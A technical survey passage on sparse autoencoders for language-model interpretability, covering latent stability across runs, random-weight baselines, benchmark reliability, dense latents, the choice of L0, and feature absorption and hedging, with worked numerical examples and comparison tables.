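In the TopK SAEs of Song and colleagues, frequently active latents matched their partners much more closely than rare ones did. Latents active fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 with their partners, while the most frequent ones reached 0.96. This fits the results on artificial data, where SAEs found the common directions first.

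Gerasimov and colleagues found that most latents returned either in nearly every training run (stable) or in almost none (unstable). They then removed some of each kind, taking out four times as many unstable latents to make up for their lower activity. Removing the stable ones still did far more harm to the reconstruction and to the language model's predictions. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned word fragments 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones.

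The unstable latents from different runs lay in much the same subspace, even though their individual directions differed, so they were not simply noise. Dictionary learning has the same ambiguity when two sources always appear together. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial features confined to a low-dimensional subspace.

A latent that doesn't reappear when an SAE is retrained may still be correct. In one artificial test, Song and colleagues gave SAEs 160 latents for 80 true features. The latents that best matched the true features had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 to them, but the agreement between two runs was only 0.77, because several latents could fit the same feature and each run produced a different selection. In SAEs trained on real networks, Paulo and Belrose found latents that weren't shared between runs but had accurate descriptions, such as one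 for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Across nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in the other eight. A single run therefore probably misses many interpretable latents.

#### More data

Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million, all with the same number of training steps. For BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents that strictly matched the reference rose from 2% to 17% to 29%. For ReLU SAEs, it rose from 28% to 47%. Reconstruction quality came close to the reference's much earlier, so a researcher who watched only reconstruction would stop training long before the dictionary had settled.

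Even at 5 million tokens, matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same partner for 67% of the BatchTopK latents, though usually not a close one. Some of this agreement may come from starting the SAEs with the same random weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give for ReLU SAEs, the latent has the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights had been different. Korznikov and colleagues observed that decoder directions are still close to their starting points early in training, after most of the improvement in reconstruction has happened. Agreement could therefore be lower between SAEs that start from independent random weights and train on different amounts of data.

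Changes to the SAE can also raise agreement, but the identifiable SAE reached near-perfect agreement only on artificial data.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether the usual scores fall when an SAE can't learn properly. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, they trained SAEs with three kinds of handicap:

- Frozen decoder: the dictionary consists of random directions that never change, and only the encoder learns.
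- Soft-frozen decoder: each direction can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- Frozen encoder: the weights that determine each latent's reading are random, and only the thresholds and the dictionary learn.

The best handicapped SAEs performed about as well as fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for classifying text with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. In the editing test, researchers transfer some latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French.

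However, these figures don't all come from the same handicapped SAE. The next table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three runs.

| SAE | Explained variance | Classification with one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

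Across both models, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than the handicapped SAEs in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at classification in 21 comparisons and at editing in 20.

The handicapped SAEs are also only partly random. With a frozen decoder, the encoder still learns when each latent should be active, which is what the interpretability and classification tests measure. With a soft-frozen decoder, a direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any feature perpendicular to that starting direction, whereas a typical chance overlap in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions is about 0.02. The editing test allows further learning because it trains a mask that selects which latents to transfer.

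The frozen encoder comes closest to a test of random latents, and it did worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7 for interpretability. But a random weighted sum of activations might be expected to give almost no interpretable latents, so even 30% is a reason not to treat interpretability as proof that a latent represents a feature.

### SAEs on untrained transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Written descriptions of 100 latents from each SAE predicted the latents' activity about equally well for trained and random models. The descriptions were much less accurate for a control in which every token received a new random vector each time it appeared.

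In a random transformer, the word "bank" still enters as the same vector every time, and later layers preserve much of this information. If the input vectors are x = Dz, with a sparse code z, multiplying them by a random matrix W gives WDz, which mixes the same sparse sources along different directions. An SAE can therefore find real structure that comes from the text rather than from training. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks might even make the activations sparser, but they leave open which effect matters more.

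Heap and colleagues did find one measure that separated trained models from random ones, which was how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. In random models it stayed low, so the latents mostly responded to one token or a few. Even with an accurate description, a latent that responds to a single token is therefore poor evidence of what a network has learned.

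### Are the scores or the dictionaries at fault?

If random baselines score as well as trained SAEs, either the SAEs have learned little or the scores are not sensitive enough to show what they learned. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six scores from SAEBench, the standard suite, by scoring the same SAE repeatedly, following SAEs through training, and comparing the scores with true feature recovery on SynthSAEBench.

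Two of the scores failed badly. Targeted probe perturbation, a removal test much like the one Liu and Han used to compare ICA with SAEs, had a correlation of −0.03 with true recovery at its standard setting. Spurious correlation removal, which deletes latents tied to a misleading clue and checks whether a biased classifier improves, ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. When the tests removed 500 latents, both scores fell as training went on.

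Classification with a few latents was more reliable, but its scores saturated. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, although the average cosine between its directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. An SAE with a mediocre dictionary can therefore still classify almost perfectly.

The scores are also noisy. On a public SAE for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, Chanin found that two single measurements of one-latent classification must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between 0.72 and 0.69 in the frozen-decoder test is smaller than this, and Korznikov and colleagues didn't find it significant even after averaging three runs. A version of the classification test with 113 datasets instead of 5 reduced the threshold to 0.004, but it still had trouble separating variants of one architecture. The interpretability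 and editing scores require real text or a real language model, so they can't be checked against SynthSAEBench.

The null tests are therefore mainly evidence against the scores, as Korznikov and colleagues also conclude. Agreement between runs distinguishes trained SAEs from random ones better. Two SAEs with frozen decoders and different random starts would share almost no directions. Even with soft-frozen decoders, two latents that had moved as far as possible towards the same feature would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.36. Fully trained SAEs share 30% to 42% of their latents by a much stricter standard, so training finds reproducible structure that the usual scores barely reflect. But agreement can't show that the network learned this structure, because latents for single words might reappear just as reliably in SAEs trained on a random transformer.

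The evidence against the dictionaries themselves comes from the artificial data, where SAEs with the correct size and sparsity still missed most of the rare directions. Repeated training is also least able to confirm rare features, because the latents that represent them are the least likely to reappear when an SAE is retrained.

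## Signals in a network that are active most of the time

Suppose a microphone records a conversation over the hum of a refrigerator. The hum is a real source with its own column in the mixing matrix, but it never stops, so a sparsity penalty applies to it at every moment. An l1 penalty of weight λ shrinks every strength toward zero by λ/2, so if λ = 1 and the hum alternates between +0.4 and −0.4, the penalty removes it completely. A click of strength 5 that occurs once in 1,000 samples is only reduced to 4.5. Yet over those 1,000 samples, the hum's squared strengths add up to 160, and the click's to only 25.

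Audio engineers can isolate a steady hum even though it is always active, because it is sparse in frequency. ICA can also find it, because a sine wave is far from Gaussian, with an excess kurtosis of −1.5. A standard SAE processes each activation vector separately, so it can't use a signal's steadiness. But if a dense signal is strong enough, including it improves the fit by more than it adds to the sparsity penalty, and the SAE learns latents that are active on a large share of tokens.

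### Artefacts of training or signals in the network

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) defines a latent as dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens, and some are active on nearly 50%. The paper's counts imply that the Gemma Scope SAE for the last layer of Gemma 2 2B has about 105 dense latents out of 16,384. That is less than 1% of the dictionary, but on average, at least ten of them are active on each token.

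Many of these dense latents look uninterpretable, and researchers often dismissed them as noise. In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained why training allows them. An L0 penalty depends only on the average frequency across all latents, so one latent active on 40% of tokens adds as much to the penalty as four latents active on 10% each. The penalty therefore does little to prevent a dense latent that helps reconstruction.

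To find out whether dense latents come from the training procedure or from the activations, Sun and colleagues ran a removal experiment.

1. Train a TopK SAE on the last layer of Gemma 2 2B and find the subspace that its dense latents span.
2. Set the part of every activation vector that lies in this subspace to zero, and train a new SAE on the rest.
3. For comparison, remove the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents instead, and train a third SAE.

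The second SAE learned almost no dense latents, while the third still learned many. This held with both 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The number of dense latents settled early in training and didn't fall later. An earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that SAEs with different random starts learn different dense latents in much the same subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues saw the same pattern in unstable latents generally.

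Dense latents therefore depend on something in the activations, not on training alone. But this doesn't show that the network has dense features. Suppose that 50 independent features, each active on 1% of tokens, all have a component along one direction. At least one of them is active on about 40% of tokens, so a latent that reads this direction would be dense even though every feature is sparse. Removing the direction would also remove this latent. Sun and colleagues accept that some dense latents may be noisy aggregates of this kind. Their removal experiment also covered only the last layer, where the dense latents differ in kind from those in the middle of the model.

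### Why dense latents come in opposite pairs

Most dense latents have a partner pointing in the opposite direction. To measure this, Sun and colleagues multiplied the cosine between two latents' encoder weights by the cosine between their decoder directions, and took each latent's highest product with any other latent. An exactly opposite pair scores (−1)(−1) = 1. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. Two identical latents would also score 1, but the high scores all came from cosines near −1. The pattern appeared in GPT-2 and Gemma, and with both TopK and JumpReLU.

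In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, Dorrell (2026) explains the pairs by solving the simplest case exactly. Each data point is a single number x, latent strengths can't be negative, and the penalty is the l1 norm. The SAE reconstructs x as a constant b, plus the strength of any latent that points up, minus the strength of any that points down. When the penalty is very small, the fit is exact and the total strength is at least |x − b|. The best constant is the median of the data, because it minimizes the average distance to the data points.

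| Source on five tokens | Best b | Latent pointing up | Latent pointing down | Total strength | Total if b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 2, 4 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 2, 4 | Not needed | 6 | 6 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 | 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 6 | 10 |

A source that is inactive more than half the time has a median of zero, so one latent is enough. For a denser source, the median lies inside the range, and the best solution has two opposite latents. A separate cluster of very high values doesn't justify a third latent, a possibility Dorrell raised, because the pair already achieves the lowest possible total. The median also limits how dense the latents can be, since at most half the data lie on either side of it. This fits the observation that dense latents aren't active on more than about 50% of tokens.

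In the second row, the source is active on 80% of tokens and never negative, but the SAE represents it with two latents that are each active on 40%. One of them is strongest when the source is absent. A researcher who studied the latents one at a time might describe two features where the data contain one. The objective therefore splits a dense source into a pair of opposite latents. Such a pair doesn't show that the source is a single feature, because the objective would split the sum of many sparse features in the same way.

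Dorrell's proof assumes an l1 penalty and ideal codes, whereas the SAEs that Sun and colleagues studied limit L0. The result is probably similar for them. The best constant would lie where many tokens are concentrated, so those tokens would need no latent, while values above and below it would need separate latents. According to Dorrell, these pairs of latents disappear if latents can be negative, as in *AbsTopK* (2025), an SAE designed for features with two directions.

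Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) also describes dense features without opposite pairs, in a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. A transcoder is like an SAE but predicts the output of some of a model's layers instead of reconstructing its own input. The two dense features most nearly opposite in meaning, one for tokens that are unlikely to end a sentence and one for tokens that might, had a cosine similarity of only −0.14. This is further evidence that the pairs result from the reconstruction objective.

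### What the dense latents respond to

Sun and colleagues sorted dense latents into six kinds. They tested only two of them by intervening in the model.

| Kind | What it follows | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation above 0.4 in size |
| Context-binding | Which of a text's main ideas is current | Steering the model's continuations |
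| Nullspace | In some cases, how uncertain the model is about the next token | Removing the latent's direction |
| Alphabet | First letter of possible next tokens | At least 90 of the 100 tokens that the latent most promotes or suppresses share a letter |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words like "the" | Word class predicts activity with an AUC of about 0.8 (0.5 is chance) |
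| Principal component | The direction of greatest variance | Cosine above 0.75 |

Position is a natural candidate for a dense signal, since a model always needs information about how far into a sentence it is. Adding artificial line breaks didn't affect the paragraph-position latents, so they follow real paragraph breaks and not just the line-break character. This test doesn't show that the model uses these latents.

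The best causal evidence concerns uncertainty. A language model's last step multiplies the activation vector by a matrix to give every possible next token a score, and some directions in the vector hardly affect the scores. But the model first divides the vector by its overall size, so extra length along one of these directions shrinks everything else. For example, if the part that affects the scores has length 3 and the other part grows from 0 to 4, the total length grows from 3 to 5, and all differences between scores shrink to 60%. With only two candidate tokens, a lead of 2 becomes 1.2, and the leading token's probability falls from 88% to 77%. The model can become less certain this way without changing which token scores highest.

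In the last layer, only 0.4% of latents had more than a fifth of their encoder weight in the ten least influential directions, but three quarters of those latents were dense. Sun and colleagues removed the directions of the latents most concentrated in those ten and measured the entropy of the predictions, which is higher when the model is less certain. Some removals changed the entropy far more than removing random latents did, and one pair had a particularly large effect. The effect shrank substantially when they held the division by size fixed, which supports both the proposed mechanism and the link to entropy. Other latents of this kind had little effect on entropy, so their role is unknown.

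The context-binding latents are harder to interpret because the distinction they draw varies between texts. A pair in layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues had Gemma continue such texts while they pushed its activations towards one latent of a pair. Another language model then judged which latent's earlier passages the continuation resembled. Among the continuations whose verdict changed, 81.5% changed in the intended direction for one pair and 76.5% for another, compared with about 50% expected if steering had no effect. These were among the better pairs, so steering has a real but moderate effect.

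When the judge instead compared the continuations with passages from other texts, the share of unclear verdicts rose from 2–5% to 53–80% for the highest-scoring pairs. One explanation is that the direction works like a register, which holds whatever idea is current in the text. If so, its meaning changes from text to text while its column stays the same, which violates an assumption of every separation method. Sun and colleagues couldn't rule out that the latents instead represent a general property that is hard to describe.

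For the other kinds, the evidence comes from correlations or from the SAE's weights. *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* (Stolfo et al., 2025), an earlier workshop paper, linked dense latents to the main directions of variance. The later study found that one pair of latents consistently matches the first of these directions, but that most dense latents don't align with even the top five. Overall, the later study explained fewer than half of all dense latents. Anthropic found plausible interpretations for 6 of the 10 densest features in its transcoder, including features for commas and line breaks. It was surprised that these hadn't split into rarer features, since the dictionary had room for 30 million.

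### Penalising dense latents

Smith and colleagues tried to remove dense latents by adding a term to the sparsity penalty that grows with the square of a latent's frequency. The penalty for a latent with frequency p is p(1 + p/p₀), where p₀ is the frequency above which the added term is larger than the original one. With p₀ at 10%, the penalty is 2.0 for one latent active on 40% of tokens and 0.8 in total for four latents active on 10% each. Under a plain L0 penalty, it is 0.4 in both cases.

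They tested this on SAEs with 131,000 latents for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. It removed most of the dense latents with only a modest loss in reconstruction. The remaining latents also tended to be easier to describe than those of a standard JumpReLU SAE when each latent was weighted by how often it was active.

But the penalty could also hide a dense signal instead of removing an artefact, because an SAE can reduce the penalty by splitting one dense latent into several rarer ones that are just as hard to interpret. Smith and colleagues raised this possibility and weren't sure that dense latents should be removed. A reader of the post, *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, objected in a comment that dense latents might span a real dense subspace. If so, an SAE that split them could describe the model less accurately even as its interpretability scores improved.

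In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) penalized latents that activate often when they trained public SAEs for the Gemma 3 models. Finding few dense latents in those SAEs would therefore not be evidence that Gemma 3 has few dense signals.

### When the SAE activates too few latents

Dense latents also take up part of the L0 that training allows. If ten are active on each token, they use a quarter of an L0 of 40. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) showed in *Sparse but Wrong* that a poorly chosen L0 can make the dictionary itself wrong, though researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice between sparsity and accuracy.

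Their smallest test had five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each was active 40% of the time, so on average two were active at once (a true L0 of 2.0). The first feature was positively correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2.0 learned all five directions. With an L0 of 1.8, the SAE moved away from the true directions during training even though it started at them, and the latents for the other four features each contained a positive component of the first feature's direction. This component was negative when the correlation was negative, and absent when there was no correlation.

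Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proved that this is a property of the objective, using two perpendicular features and an SAE that can activate only one latent at a time. Suppose that the first feature is active alone on 30% of tokens and together with the second on 20%, always at strength 1. If the first latent tilts 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) towards the second feature, the average squared error rises by 0.003 because of the tokens with one feature, but falls by 0.040 because of the tokens with both. For small tilts, the increase is proportional to the square of the tilt and the decrease to the tilt itself, so some tilt always lowers the total error, and the true dictionary is not a local minimum.

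The sign of the correlation matters in the five-feature test because the SAE's constant already accounts for each feature's average strength. If two features are each active 40% of the time, the first is active on 64% of the tokens that contain the second when their correlation is 0.4, and on 16% when it is −0.4. When the SAE has to leave the first feature out, the second feature's latent can reduce the error by adding some of the first feature if the correlation is positive, or subtracting some if it is negative.

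A larger test had 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true directions and held to the same L0. Researchers who followed the standard practice of comparing reconstruction at equal sparsity would therefore reject the correct dictionary. An L0 of 18 also caused mixing but left many latents correct, whereas an L0 of 5 affected every latent. Starting with L0 too high is safer than starting too low, because lowering it from 20 to 11 during training recovered the features, while raising it from 2 to 11 left many of them wrong.

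#### Choosing L0 without knowing the features

When latents mix the same features, their decoder directions become more alike. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore propose training SAEs at several values of L0 and computing the average absolute cosine between all pairs of decoder directions. In the 50-feature test, this average was lowest at the true L0. JumpReLU SAEs also tended to settle near the true L0 over a wide range of penalty weights.

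They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, the average cosine rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Classification using a few latents, tested on more than 100 tasks, was best at about the same L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, and McDougall and colleagues chose targets between 10 and 150.

The agreement between the two measures is good evidence that a very low L0 harms an SAE, but weaker evidence for an L0 of 200 in particular. For Gemma, the average cosine barely changed over a wide range of L0, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend it mainly for ruling out values that are clearly wrong. Classification is also an easy test to pass, since Chanin later found that SAEs with mediocre dictionaries can classify almost perfectly. Some evidence also favors a lower L0, since Smith and colleagues found that latents were harder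 to describe at a higher L0 in nearly all the SAEs they tested when they weighted interpretability scores by frequency.

The best L0 also depends on the size of the dictionary. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE only 25 latents for the 50 features, the latents were cleanest near an L0 of 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most common. A value of 200 for 32,768 latents is therefore not an estimate of how many features Gemma activates on a token. It would already be close to the limit for recovering codes, because the counting rule from compressed sensing asks for

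2 × 200 × ln(32,768/200) ≈ 2,040 dimensions,

and Gemma 2 2B has 2,304. Even the right L0 may not be enough, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found on SynthSAEBench. A single L0 might also suit some latents and not others. On Gemma, an L0 of 750 seemed too high for some latents and too low for others.

#### The same choice in deconvolution

Seismic analysts make a similar choice when they set the penalty weight λ. If they know the pulse, too high a value only removes weak spikes and shrinks the rest. In blind deconvolution, where the pulse is also estimated, too high a value can change the pulse as well. With Choudhary and Mitra's ambiguous trace, a preference for fewer spikes moves a repeated echo from the reflectivity into the pulse. The error is similar when an SAE with too low an L0 moves part of one feature into the direction of another.

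With field data, an analyst can estimate the noise from neighbouring traces, as Iqbal and colleagues did, and then lower λ until the misfit is about as large as that noise. Network activations have no measurement noise, so everything an SAE fails to reconstruct is part of the signal, and the size of the misfit doesn't show which L0 is right.

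## Features that depend on one another

One concept in text can imply another, which makes their features correlated. Every labrador is a dog, so if 25% of tokens involve a dog and 5% involve a labrador, the two on–off features have a correlation of 0.40. Two people's voices in a room don't imply each other, and even if they get louder together, they stay uncorrelated because their sound pressures have random signs, which on–off features lack.

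ICA can't exactly recover correlated sources such as "labrador" and "dog", and these sources also violate the conditions behind some guarantees for sparse methods. Nelson and colleagues require that, for each latent, some pair of codes has only that latent in common. "Labrador" fails this condition because any two codes that contain it also contain "dog".

### Why a "dog" latent can ignore labradors

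If a network stores "dog" and "labrador" along perpendicular directions of length 1, a labrador gives the point (1, 1) and any other dog gives (1, 0). Two dictionaries reproduce both points exactly.

| | Separate latents | One latent combines both features |
|---|---|---|
| Directions | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2 |
| Code for another dog | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Code for a labrador | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
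| l1 norm for a labrador | 2 | 1.41 |
| Average l1 norm per token | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Average L0 per token | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The second dictionary is sparser by either measure, so training favours a "dog" latent that does not activate on labradors. A one-pass encoder can easily produce this code. For the "dog" latent, it subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which gives 1 for other dogs and 0 for labradors.

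Every small step towards the combined latent also lowers the penalty, so no barrier separates the two solutions. If the second latent's direction is proportional to (δ, 1), the l1 norm for a labrador is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which falls from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1.

Researchers distinguish three ways in which related features distort a dictionary. Splitting replaces a general latent with several specific ones. Bricken and colleagues found a single latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, in one SAE, and separate latents for its digits, its letters and encoded ASCII text in a larger one. Absorption leaves the general latent in place, but it fails to activate on some cases, which more specific latents cover. Hedging occurs when the dictionary has too few latents to represent two related features separately, so one latent mixes them.

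| | Splitting | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog" and its breeds | Only breed latents remain | "Dog" latent is silent on labradors | "Dog" latent contains some "labrador" |
| Cause | Sparsity | Sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Gets worse with | More latents | More latents | Fewer latents |
| Relation between features | General and specific | General and specific | Any correlation |

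### The missing "short"

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named the second effect and reproduced it with four perpendicular features. One was active 25% of the time and the others 5% each. When the features were independent, an SAE with four latents recovered them. When one of the rare features could appear only together with the common one, but was still active 5% of the time, the SAE learned the combined latent.

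*A is for Absorption* uses spelling to look for absorption in a language model, because the first letter of a word is easy to check. The paper trains a linear classifier for each letter on Gemma 2 2B's activations for prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T", then compares each classifier with the most similar latent in Google's public SAEs. No SAE does as well as the classifiers.

In one SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, the main latent for words that start with S had an F1 of 0.81 but did not activate on "short". A latent for the word "short" activated instead. Its direction overlapped with that of a "starts with S" classifier only about a fifth as much as the main latent's did, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along the classifier's direction.

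Chanin and colleagues then removed latents one at a time. For "short", removing the word's own latent affected the model's spelling far more than removing any other. When they first took the "starts with S" component out of that latent's direction, removing the latent had hardly any effect. This is good evidence that the model used the "starts with S" feature on "short" even though the latent for that feature did not activate.

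A token counted as absorbed if the classifier recognised its letter, the main latents for that letter did not activate, and one other latent had a much larger effect than the rest. Wider and sparser SAEs had more absorption, and every SAE tested had some. The count is probably too low, since it leaves out tokens on which several latents together represent the letter or the main latent is only weakened. The method also can't be used after layer 17, because attention has already moved the information about the letter to a later token. *SAEBench* (2025) replaced the intervention with a measure of how much each latent contributes along the classifier's direction, so later absorption rates aren't directly comparable with those from 2024.

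The general latent can weaken when both features are active even if the link between them is imperfect. In another test with artificial data, the specific feature appeared without the general one in 5% of its occurrences. The general latent had a strength of 0.67 when both features were active, compared with 1.00 when only the general feature was active.

### Too few latents

Using a smaller dictionary reduces absorption but causes hedging. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studied the simplest case, an SAE with one latent and data with two perpendicular features, the first of which was active 25% of the time.

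| Chance of the second feature when the first is active | When it is inactive | What the latent learns | Effect of a strong l1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | The first feature | None needed |
| 20% | 0% | The first plus some of the second | Mixing remains |
| 20% | 10% | The first plus some of the second | Mixing disappears |
| 10% | 20% | The first minus some of the second | Mixing remains |

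The second row has the same probabilities as the dogs and labradors. If there is only one latent and it points exactly along "dog", the average squared error is 0.050, all from labradors. Tilting the latent 13 degrees towards "labrador" reduces the error to 0.038, the lowest possible with one direction and no added constant. The latent then contains about 0.24 times as much "labrador" as "dog", close to the quarter that the trained SAE learned.

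The penalty doesn't help in this row because "labrador" never appears without "dog", so mixing it in doesn't make the latent active on any more tokens. In the third row, mixing does make the latent active on more tokens, and raising the penalty weight from 0.001 to 0.1 removed the mixing. Adding a second latent also removed the mixing in the last two rows, but with dogs and labradors it leads to absorption.

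To measure hedging in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on 250 million tokens, added 64 latents, and trained on another 250 million. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that a new one took over, the old latent's decoder direction should have shifted along the new one's. They compared each SAE with a copy that received no new latents, and subtracted the shift along random directions.

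The shift was largest in narrow dictionaries, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer. It fell as the dictionaries grew but was still above zero at 65,536 latents, the largest size tested. L0 mattered much less than size, although an L0 that is too low can also make latents mix correlated features. In one SAE, a single new latent responded to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most to it responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link style sheets.

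No dictionary size avoids both feature absorption and feature hedging. A language model probably has more features than any SAE has latents, so even a dictionary wide enough to absorb some features will hedge on others.

### A general condition

Dorrell derived a condition that explains all of these effects. It applies to any dictionary that minimises squared error plus an l1 penalty with ideal, non-negative codes. Roughly, a latent is stable if the other latents still cover their full range of strengths when that latent is inactive.

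For two latents whose directions are an angle θ apart, the check has three steps.

1. Take the strengths of the second latent, subtract their average, and divide by the absolute value of the lowest result. The lowest value is now −1.
2. Find the range of these values over the tokens on which the first latent is inactive.
3. Check that −cos θ lies within this range. Then swap the two latents and repeat.

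A "labrador" latent that is active on 5% of tokens at strength 1 has scaled values of −1 when inactive and 19 when active. Labradors never occur without dogs, so only the value −1 occurs while "dog" is inactive. The pair therefore passes only if cos θ = 1, which would make the two directions identical. If labradors were independent of dogs, both values would occur while "dog" was inactive, and the pair would pass at any angle.

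Absorption restores the range by making the "dog" latent inactive on labradors. The "labrador" latent is then sometimes active while "dog" is inactive, so the new pair meets the condition. Splitting has the same effect, since a token about one breed is usually not about another. The condition depends on range rather than correlation, so strongly correlated features can meet it if each sometimes appears alone.

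A related effect, called hedging, can occur when a feature has no latent of its own. If the dictionary contains "dog" but not "labrador", the best "dog" latent must include some of the "labrador" direction.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient for a latent to be stable. The artificial features that appeared apart 5% of the time would meet it, yet the trained SAE still partly absorbed one of them.

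#### The test on GPT-2

Dorrell checked the condition on an SAE trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small with English web text. Among the 3,700 latents that were active often enough to test, none of the 14 million pairs violated it. English Wikipedia produced no violations either, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. On French text, a latent for French loan words was active whenever a latent for "as" or "like" was, so the first had become a more general feature that included the second. On code, a latent for stray spaces was active whenever a latent for nested indentation was. On ordinary web text, the indentation latent responded to islands and beaches.

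The test is lenient because the range depends only on extreme values. A pair can pass because of a single token on which the specific latent is strongly active without the general one. The violations on unfamiliar text show that pairs can still fail, and Dorrell suggests using the test as a quick check of whether an SAE suits new data.

The training objective removes strict hierarchies from the dictionary whether or not the network has them, so the clean result on familiar text doesn't mean that GPT-2 lacks general and specific features.

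#### What happens as the dictionary grows

If two latents with different directions are active on the same token, a single latent pointing at that token's activation vector can reproduce their sum with a smaller l1 norm. With unlimited latents, the best dictionary therefore has one latent for each direction from the SAE's constant to a data point. Data points in the same direction can share a latent, and points very close to the constant need none.

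Dogs and labradors give only two rays, but independent features give many more. For ten colours and ten shapes, each either present or absent, an SAE needs 20 latents to represent them separately. If every object has one colour and one shape, each of the 100 combinations has its own ray, so the best dictionary of unlimited size has a latent for each combination, such as "red triangle". If the features also vary in strength, almost every token may have its own ray.

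Real SAEs are far from this limit, and a one-pass encoder couldn't reach it exactly, but they seem to move towards it. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Leask and others that after a dictionary doubled in size, only a third of the larger dictionary's latents represented new concepts. The rest represented much the same concepts as the smaller dictionary, but more sparsely. A larger dictionary therefore isn't necessarily closer to the network's own features.

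### Nested dictionaries and other remedies

A Matryoshka SAE counteracts absorption by making the first part of its dictionary reconstruct the activations without the rest. Bussmann and colleagues used five nested dictionaries, from 2,048 latents to 65,536, and trained on the sum of their reconstruction errors. Suppose that the smallest contains "dog" but not "labrador". On a labrador, its squared error is 1 if the "dog" latent is active at strength 1 and 2 if the latent is inactive. This increase in error can outweigh the sparsity gained by leaving the latent inactive.

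On Gemma 2 2B, a Matryoshka SAE reduced absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 compared with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, both at an L0 of 40. The average number of latents needed to recognise a first letter fell from three to one. Explained variance dropped from 72% to 70%, and training took about 50% longer. In a small model trained on children's stories, a latent for female words stopped activating on "Lily" when an ordinary SAE's dictionary grew from 300 latents to 1,000. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents kept the general latent intact alongside more specific ones.

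Later methods change the penalty instead. OrtSAE discourages latents from having similar directions. *C²R* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026) also accounts for how strongly latents with similar directions activate across a batch of tokens. For each latent, it computes the square root of the sum of its squared strengths over the batch. In a batch with 20 other dogs and 5 labradors, the two roots add up to √25 + √5 = 7.24 with separate latents and √20 + √10 = 7.63 with absorption. The l1 norm, by contrast, is lower with absorption, at 27.1 against 30. C²R multiplies the sum of the roots by the squared cosine of the angle between the two latents' directions, so perpendicular latents add no penalty.

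Jin and colleagues compared the methods at an L0 of 100. The table gives absorption rates, and the Gemma figures are averages over five runs.

| SAE | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.007 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.098 | 0.003 |
| C²R | 0.066 | 0.041 | 0.002 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.035 | 0.003 |

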